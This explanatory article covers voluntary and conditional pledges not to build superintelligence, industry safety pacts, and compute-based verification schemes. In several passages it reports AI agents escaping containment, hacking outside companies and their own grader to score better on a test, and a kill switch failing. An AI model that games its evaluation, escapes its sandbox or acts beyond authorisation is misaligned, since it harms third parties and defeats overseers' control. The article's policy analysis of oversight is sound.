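# Voluntary pledges not to build superintelligence, and the monitoring of computing power needed to check them

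## What a pledge not to build superintelligence would cover

A pledge not to build superintelligence, or non-construction pledge, is a developer's promise not to create an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, or not to train any system beyond a stated limit. Few organisations are in a position to make one, because training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can cost billions of dollars. The companies and state projects able to do this are called frontier developers. Supporters of such a pledge fear that nobody could control a superintelligence once it existed, and the harms they list range from economic obsolescence to human extinction. Much of the argument over pledges, though, is about trust more than those harms. A developer that stops falls behind any rival that secretly continues, so it matters a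 great deal whether outsiders can tell who has stopped.

### Two uses of one word

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats every human chess player does not meet this definition, because it excels in only one domain. Nor would a system that did every office job about as well as a competent employee, because it would not greatly exceed human performance.

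The word also has an official American use that has little to do with Bostrom's. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which is the one US law already had for AI. It covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set, including a spam filter. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The governor of California has told state agencies to keep using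 "artificial intelligence".

In the debate about pledges, "superintelligence" still means roughly what Bostrom meant by it. A company that pledged not to build "Super Intelligence" in the federal sense, by contrast, would have to give up most or all of the software business.

### Promise, pact, law and treaty

Restraint can take four forms, which differ in whom they bind and in how easily a developer can get out.

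The simplest pledge is a unilateral promise, in which one developer announces a limit for itself. It requires no negotiation, but the developer can withdraw it just as easily, and it doesn't bind rivals. Some developers might therefore prefer a conditional pledge to stop or slow down only if rivals verifiably do the same. Staff at several of these companies seem to doubt that their employers can arrange a slowdown alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that they had asked the US government for help planning one.

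In an agreement among companies, each signatory limits itself in return for the others doing so. A prominent US example is the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump announced in September 2026 and which the heads of the country's biggest technology and AI companies signed. They agreed to keep internal controls on their systems, bring in external auditors, and ensure their models do not hack into other systems. Trump called the deal "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that falls short, and noted that companies can apparently pick their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The terms that TechSpot describes concern how AI systems behave and include no promise not to build superintelligence.

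A domestic law binds every developer in the country, whether or not they agree to it, and courts and regulators can enforce it, but it does not apply abroad. Legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026, but no country has yet enacted such a ban.

A treaty binds states, which must then restrain the companies on their own soil. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. It would require governments to cap the size of training runs, restrict research that could undermine the cap, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices) outside monitored facilities. No state has adopted the draft. The survey *Hardware-Level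 Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) places international proposals in general at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

### Checking a promise and making it stick

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping its promise, and enforcement means preventing, stopping or punishing a breach. Either can exist without the other, though writers on AI policy often mention them together. For example, power records and satellite images might reveal a forbidden training run at a company that signed a voluntary pact. If the pact contains no penalty, the company can finish the run and suffer only bad publicity. Conversely, a statute might threaten executives with prison, but if inspectors cannot tell a forbidden run from ordinary business, probably no one will be punished.

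The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists three purposes of verification: detecting breaches, deterring them, and letting a party that has complied show that it has. The third may matter most for a voluntary pledge. If rivals cannot tell that a company has really stopped, they will keep racing against what they imagine it is doing, and the company will gain little from stopping.

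Some arrangements combine monitoring with enforcement. The board describes a scheme in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and firms that rent out computing power would check for that notice before granting access. The rental firms would learn who was planning to train such a model and could refuse them access.

### The calls of 2023 and 2025

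The idea of asking developers to stop reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. It came out on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would oversee.

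The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" does not specify how to measure power. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff proposed using the total amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. A pause could then apply to runs above some threshold, though they did not name one. They also believed that the labs would privately welcome a pause, and that a public commitment by all of them would reduce the competitive pressure on each.

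No leading lab paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. A year later, the institute noted that AI companies had put vast sums into infrastructure for even larger models.

Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement is a single sentence with no time limit. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

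The signatories were unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's press release, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, who once advised Trump, Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former president of Ireland, evangelical leaders, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. None of the people it mentions runs a frontier AI developer. By 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures. It also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. The institute released the poll to accompany its own campaign, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

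Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said that the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", but it does fit the two conditions under which the ban could be lifted. The campaign also defines superintelligence inconsistently. The press release describes it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the preamble, as reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, says "essentially all cognitive tasks". A developer could meet the first definition well before the second, which is one example of how hard it is to say what would count as a breach.

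Both times, the institute asked for restraint without offering a way to check it. The 2023 letter used the word "verifiable" and recommended that regulators eventually track "large pools of computational capability", but it assigned nobody to check compliance during the six months and gave no number to check against. The 2025 sentence does not say who would impose the prohibition or who would decide that scientists had reached consensus.

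### Why people propose to watch the chips

The 2023 FAQ's suggestion to count computation has since become the standard starting point for designing a check. Skilled staff at AI developers combine three technical inputs: data, algorithms, and computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) assesses each input, and the finished model, by how easily an outsider can detect it, measure it, and keep others from using it, and by how few suppliers it comes from.

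| | Detectable | Excludable | Measurable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, and the paper acknowledges that its focus on deep learning, which needs especially large amounts of compute, tilts the analysis towards finding compute important. Still, access to chips is clearly easier to control than access to algorithms. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. A chip is in one place, its owner can unplug it, and any capacity one user is using is unavailable to everyone else.

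Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from the American firm Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Few firms make the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics processors (GPUs) used in data centres. Those market shares date from between 2020 and 2023, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated and finds most of the world's AI computing power in relatively few large data centres.

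An inspector can start from a data centre's physical features, but an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Even when an inspector finds a data centre, they may not know what its computers are doing.

### Counting in FLOP

The unit of account is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that go into it, and a rule that applies above some total is a compute threshold. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is that a training run gets 40% of that speed. The length of a run is then:

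days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A thousand H100s together do 4 × 10^17 useful FLOP a second, so they need 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hundred thousand of them reach 10^26 FLOP in the same 29 days.

The formula shows roughly how much hardware a cheat would have to hide. Sixteen H100s, the most that the Berkeley draft treaty would leave unmonitored, would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 500 years to reach 10^26. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a month would require hiding 100,000 chips, which at the prices and power figures above would cost some $3 billion and draw nearly 130 megawatts. With 10,000 chips, it would take under ten months.

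A threshold set at a fixed number of FLOP quickly becomes outdated. The compute used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months for over a decade. At that pace, the largest runs grow from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP in a little over three years.

All of this concerns training, which means making or changing a model, rather than inference, which means running a finished one. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it afterwards takes a few. The files for the best openly available models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to another state. A pledge not to build superintelligence therefore has to apply before a training run finishes, because outsiders could check very little if a developer promised instead to build the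 system and lock it away.

### Four positions

People disagree about whether a pledge not to build superintelligence needs verification or legal force behind it. Believers in self-restraint think the few developers concerned understand the danger well enough to hold back, alone or by agreement, without being forced. Supporters of conditional restraint think a developer or state can risk stopping only if it can check that its rivals have stopped too. Advocates of a binding ban think competition will lead to broken promises, and that only law and treaty, with inspectors and penalties, will keep superintelligence from being built. Opponents of any ban think governments could not define or police what was banned, or should not try because the attempt would slow useful science and drive the work into secrecy.

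## The case for relying on developers' own restraint

The first argument for self-restraint is that few people would have to agree to it. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. A group that small can quickly settle questions that a legislature might debate for years. Most people who defend such commitments have AI safety in general in mind and may not want a pledge against superintelligence, but their reasons would also apply to one.

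### Why a promise might do the work of a law

The oldest of these reasons is speed. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading technology companies. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst, argued in the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with private sector commitments* (2023) that such commitments "can be created and refined much faster" than laws and regulations. Experience in Congress has since given the argument some support. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, told journalists in September 2026 that the House AI task force's proposals were already obsolete, because the technology had moved on and consensus was "elusive". A company can stop a training run as soon as its managers decide to. According to TechSpot, OpenAI paused training after one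 of its models escaped containment and the kill switch failed. This shows that a developer can halt its own work, though pausing after an accident is a much smaller step than giving up a whole class of future systems.

Developers also know the technology better than any regulator. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because of their complexity, and he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Yet the accord he had just signed relies on outside evaluators. Executives also do not always act on the expertise inside their own companies. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

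Restraint is also in developers' own interest. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a way to give Americans and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "safety is how trust is earned". A lot of money is at stake. Basu cites a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The courts add some pressure too, with OpenAI facing a class action over an incident in which its AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

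This kind of pressure works best on failures that customers can see and survive. A company that leaks data loses business and takes more care afterwards. Customers cannot react to a secret training run, and if a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. Investors may also push companies to move faster. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

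Finally, companies that make a promise can try out a practice, learn what works, and agree on a standard that lawmakers can later adopt. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is sympathetic to this route. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the White House accord as a path towards "a self-regulation standard" and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Elsewhere Londoño warns against rigid rules that could "smother a fast-moving technology before its benefits are fully understood".

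Even so, the same analyst does not accept every voluntary scheme. In the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, he criticised an earlier White House framework for testing AI, arguing that a framework both voluntary and unpublished would reassure nobody. The same test is useful for a pledge not to build superintelligence, because such a pledge is meant largely to reassure people.

### Sacks's reply to the labs

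Several lab leaders called for slower frontier development in September 2026, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the most insistent. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, replied that labs wanting to slow down were free to do so.

No American law obliges a company to train a more powerful model, so a lab that considers its next model too dangerous can decline to train it today without anyone's permission. A lab that asks for legislation instead is asking the government to restrain its competitors as well, including those that judge the risk differently. On Sacks's view, the lab must explain why it has not restrained itself first. This challenge is strongest against a company that warns of existential risk in a prospectus while raising money to build the technology it is warning about.

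The strength of this argument depends on where the danger comes from. A lab that fears its own next model will escape its control can remove that danger by stopping, without anyone else's cooperation. But if it fears that someone will build an uncontrollable system, stopping alone may only change who builds it, so some developers would make their restraint depend on their rivals'. Amodei seems to have this wider danger in mind. After the White House meeting, he said that "we all need to work together" to win the AI race and to win it safely.

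OpenAI, which also signed the accord, is one of the companies Sacks would trust to restrain themselves, but it disagrees with him about who should decide. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, it argues that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules, and that no single lab should settle the pace of AI innovation.

After the signing, Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

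### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The accord's title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump published it on his social network as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that the second name uses "super intelligence" in Trump's sense.

The document runs to two pages, one of which holds the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories besides Trump:

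- Sundar Pichai for Google
- Dario Amodei for Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta
- Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI
- Elon Musk for xAI
- Jensen Huang for Nvidia

Mascellino, Duball, and Hiscott and Hendrycks all list xAI, Musk's AI company, as a signatory. Some coverage names SpaceX instead. TechSpot, for example, includes "SpaceX's Elon Musk" in its list of the executives at the meeting, but xAI is better supported. No Chinese developer signed.

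The text opens from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company that trains and deploys frontier models then has to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls, which monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
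2. An internal team, which checks that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, which assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The ban on hacking was a response to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

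The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models become more capable. They wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required it. Supporters of self-regulation can fairly cite this passage as a start toward turning the promises into law, though it sets no date or condition that would oblige anyone to do so.

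### What "morally binding" amounts to

The phrase "morally binding" comes from Trump's remarks to reporters and does not appear in the passages of the accord quoted in news reports. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Asked about misuse, Trump said "we are going to nab them" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues American companies for deceiving their customers and so may be the agency best placed to act against a company that advertised an audit and then skipped it.

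The wording on auditors lets the companies choose their own. Each must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The quoted terms do not define independence, name a body to accredit auditors, or specify how often auditors should visit. The auditor examines only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so it could truthfully report that a weak set of controls was working as designed.

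The audit findings then go to the board committee, and the company can apparently keep them private. Trump also spoke of a board that would oversee the safety of AI tools. He didn't say who would sit on it, and the text provides only for a committee of each company's own directors. By the standard Londoño applied to the earlier testing framework, the audits could reassure the directors but few others.

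The commitment has become somewhat more definite since September. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force has agreed deadlines with the developers. They should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and the internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. Still, the dates give outsiders something to hold the companies to, and the government set them within about ten weeks of the signing, which is faster than most legislation.

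Critics doubt that voluntary restraint can replace binding rules. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers would reduce the risks.

### The Dumfries House Principles

A second pact followed in Britain in December 2026. King Charles III had invited technology leaders and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and about two months of negotiation produced ten principles for the responsible development of AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that hosts conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, which had not signed the White House accord.

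The Dumfries House Principles are broader and less specific than the Joint Commitment. They concern human dignity, fairness, prudence and environmental protection, and call for models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. LaCasse describes no equivalent of the four layers of audit, and reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, came closest to refusing to build superintelligence in his comments on the principles. He said that people should build AI as a tool for science and human progress, and not as an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity that we risk ceding control to". This would at least rule out one kind of system, but it is one executive's opinion, and it would permit a superintelligence that its developer believed to be a controllable tool.

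Another recent pact, President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, commits signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral to shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the pact lacks enforcement power. Shutdown mechanisms turn off systems that have already been built, so committing to them does not stop a developer from building superintelligence.

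### From how to whether

Like the Joint Commitment, the Dumfries House Principles, as LaCasse reports them, govern how companies build AI but contain no promise to refrain from building anything, including superintelligence.

A signatory of the Joint Commitment could build a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and still keep every one of its commitments. Its staff would monitor the system's capabilities during training, as the first layer requires. The internal team and an outside auditor would confirm that the monitoring works, and the board committee would read both reports. The Dumfries principles might restrain the company more, since under them a developer arguably should not build a system it cannot keep under human control. But the developer would presumably judge for itself whether it can keep control.

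To turn the accord into a non-construction pledge, the signatories would first need a limit that a company can recognise before crossing it. A cap on computation is easier to apply than a promise not to build superintelligence, because nobody knows halfway through a training run exactly what the finished model will be able to do. The companies might promise to train nothing with more than 10^26 FLOP, and could lower or raise the figure as methods changed. They could also test capabilities during training and agree to stop if a model reached certain results.

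A pledge would need to state the duty to stop explicitly. The accord requires companies to fix problems, and a company could treat a dangerous capability as a problem to fix while it continued training. The pledge would also have to cover work done through subsidiaries, contractors and partners, or a company could comply with it while paying another firm to do the training. It would also need an end date or conditions for lifting it, and someone other than the company would have to decide whether those conditions had been met. The conditions could be the scientific consensus and public support set out in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

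Many of the accord's arrangements could then support the pledge. The external auditor would compare the company's training runs with the cap, a far more definite task than judging whether controls work as intended. The auditor would need records of how many chips the company ran and for how long, and would have to check them often. At the speeds assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days, so a company could start a forbidden run after one quarterly visit and finish it before the next. The auditor would also need permission to report its findings to someone outside the company.

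## The case for stopping only if rivals can be checked

David Sacks told the labs that any company was free to slow down if it wanted to. In 2026 several leading developers instead moved towards conditional pledges, describing what they would do if their rivals also stopped and could prove it.

Before making an unconditional pledge, a company has to decide whether building superintelligence would be wrong. A company that makes a conditional pledge has already accepted that it should stop in some circumstances, so the remaining question is whether its rivals have stopped. The main attraction of this position is that inspectors can investigate that question. The drawback is that a company can keep a conditional pledge for years without changing anything it does if its rivals never meet the condition.

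### What proof would change

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. Whether the labs are in one depends on whether each would rather continue or stop if its rival stopped. The table shows how one lab might rate the four possible outcomes, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better.

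| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lab stops | 3 | 0 |
| Lab continues | 2 or 4 | 1 |

A lab that fears superintelligence even if the lab itself builds it would rate a joint stop at 3, continuing alone at 2, both labs continuing at 1, and stopping alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 3p on average, and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Stopping is better whenever p is above one half. Good monitoring could be enough to persuade this lab to stop, because it only needs to believe that its rival is more likely than not to stop too.

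A lab that mainly wants to win would rate continuing alone at 4. Continuing is then worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p it would get from stopping, so the lab would continue even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. Monitoring might still restrain this lab if its rivals would notice a breach quickly and start training again, because cheating would then gain it only a short lead. The labs' public statements imply that they are of the fearful kind, but an inspector would have to plan for labs that mainly want to win.

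### The Anthropic Institute's statement

The most explicit conditional pledge appeared on 4 June 2026 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute. The paper is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Favaro and Clark did not think this had happened yet, but they published internal figures suggesting that it was getting closer. By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People were still better at choosing which problems to work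 on.

If AI systems speed up AI research, a developer that breaks its pledge for a month gains more, and inspectors have less time to catch the breach before it becomes decisive.

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. They described systems that would let developers confirm that others around the world had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

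The word "expect" makes this sentence closer to a forecast than a promise. Anthropic could choose to slow down instead of pausing, and any pause would be temporary. The company would also have to decide which developers count as near the frontier and how much proof is enough. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they specified none of these, which for now leaves Anthropic to judge whether its own condition has been met.

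They acknowledged that the condition would be hard to meet. Several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to agree to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check the others. Even detecting a breach, a lower standard than verifying compliance, seemed harder to them than in earlier arms control, because training runs use general-purpose equipment and are easier to conceal than missile silos. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, but outsiders can't see what the chips are being used for.

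Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, since it let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites. They added that such regimes took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

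The institute promised to begin at once to research verification systems, help build them, and organise discussions with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies. None of this required Anthropic to train its models more slowly.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Seven weeks later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its one request, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was that the US government support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan reported that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, and that the signatories included senior executives.

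The letter contains no pledge, understandably, since employees cannot commit their employers. It therefore doesn't need a condition or someone to judge whether that condition has been met. Instead, the employees asked a government for the tools that a conditional pledge depends on. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

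The timing probably helped, because on 21 July OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He also said on a podcast, Axios reported, that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to adapt.

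### Amodei's reasons for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation, and this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

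Amodei had not supported the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, and still thought it had made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults that researchers need to understand, and in his view an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

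"Pacing", as Amodei uses the word, does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
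2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that this will need government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult, presumably under competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, which is to let outside evaluators judge whether it is keeping its safety commitments. This is an improvement on the June statement, which gave no role to anyone outside the company. Amodei bases the idea on bank supervision, in which regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank to work alongside its staff. But the limits on progress come in the later steps, which require other companies or governments to act.

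Some critics doubted that Anthropic was the right company to lead such an effort. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had made a similar point about the June statement, which came days after Anthropic reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A joint slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. This is a good reason not to let the leader set the terms, but it is a weaker objection to verification, since rivals who can check what Anthropic is doing have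 less need to trust its motives.

### Amodei's reasons against a pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 30 November that a stop or pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

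Verification could remove only one of Amodei's reasons for continuing to build AI, his fear of authoritarian states. Even if inspectors proved that every Chinese lab had stopped, he would still want the benefits of AI and think it possible to build it safely. His position is compatible with the June statement, which covered slowing down as well as pausing, but it suggests that Anthropic would choose to slow down rather than pause. Perfect monitoring would not by itself lead him to pledge never to build superintelligence.

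The promise in parentheses differs because it depends on what Anthropic believes about safety and, as worded, not on what rivals do. Taken literally, it commits the company to stopping alone, which Favaro and Clark had said would accomplish much less than a joint stop. Anthropic alone would decide when its belief had changed, though evaluators with good access might at least see the evidence it was relying on.

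Most of the November essay concerns legislation, which would make a slower pace compulsory for every frontier developer in the country. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, testing by government or licensed bodies, and embedded evaluators. He also proposes a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend this period, and the government could block the training or release of models that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Under such a law, a company would no longer decide for itself whether to continue, and it would not need promises from its American rivals. It would still have foreign competitors, and Amodei wants talks with China alongside continued controls on chip exports.

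Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for Congress. Embedded evaluators had begun work by the time the essay appeared. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company was delaying pretraining (the first large stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

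### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

Hours after Amodei's essay came out, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. This sounds more like a pledge not to build superintelligence than anything in Anthropic's texts does, and it does not depend on rivals. But, like Hassabis's remark about the Dumfries House Principles, it would allow a developer to build a superintelligence it believed it could control.

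The rest of the proposal does depend on rivals. Labs would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people, and would raise those limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, and Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Without at least a defined limit and someone to check it, a lab could not know whether a rival had broken the agreement.

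Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. They said OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent escaped containment, came "at a real competitive cost". This suggests why a lab might not stop for long without some assurance from its rivals.

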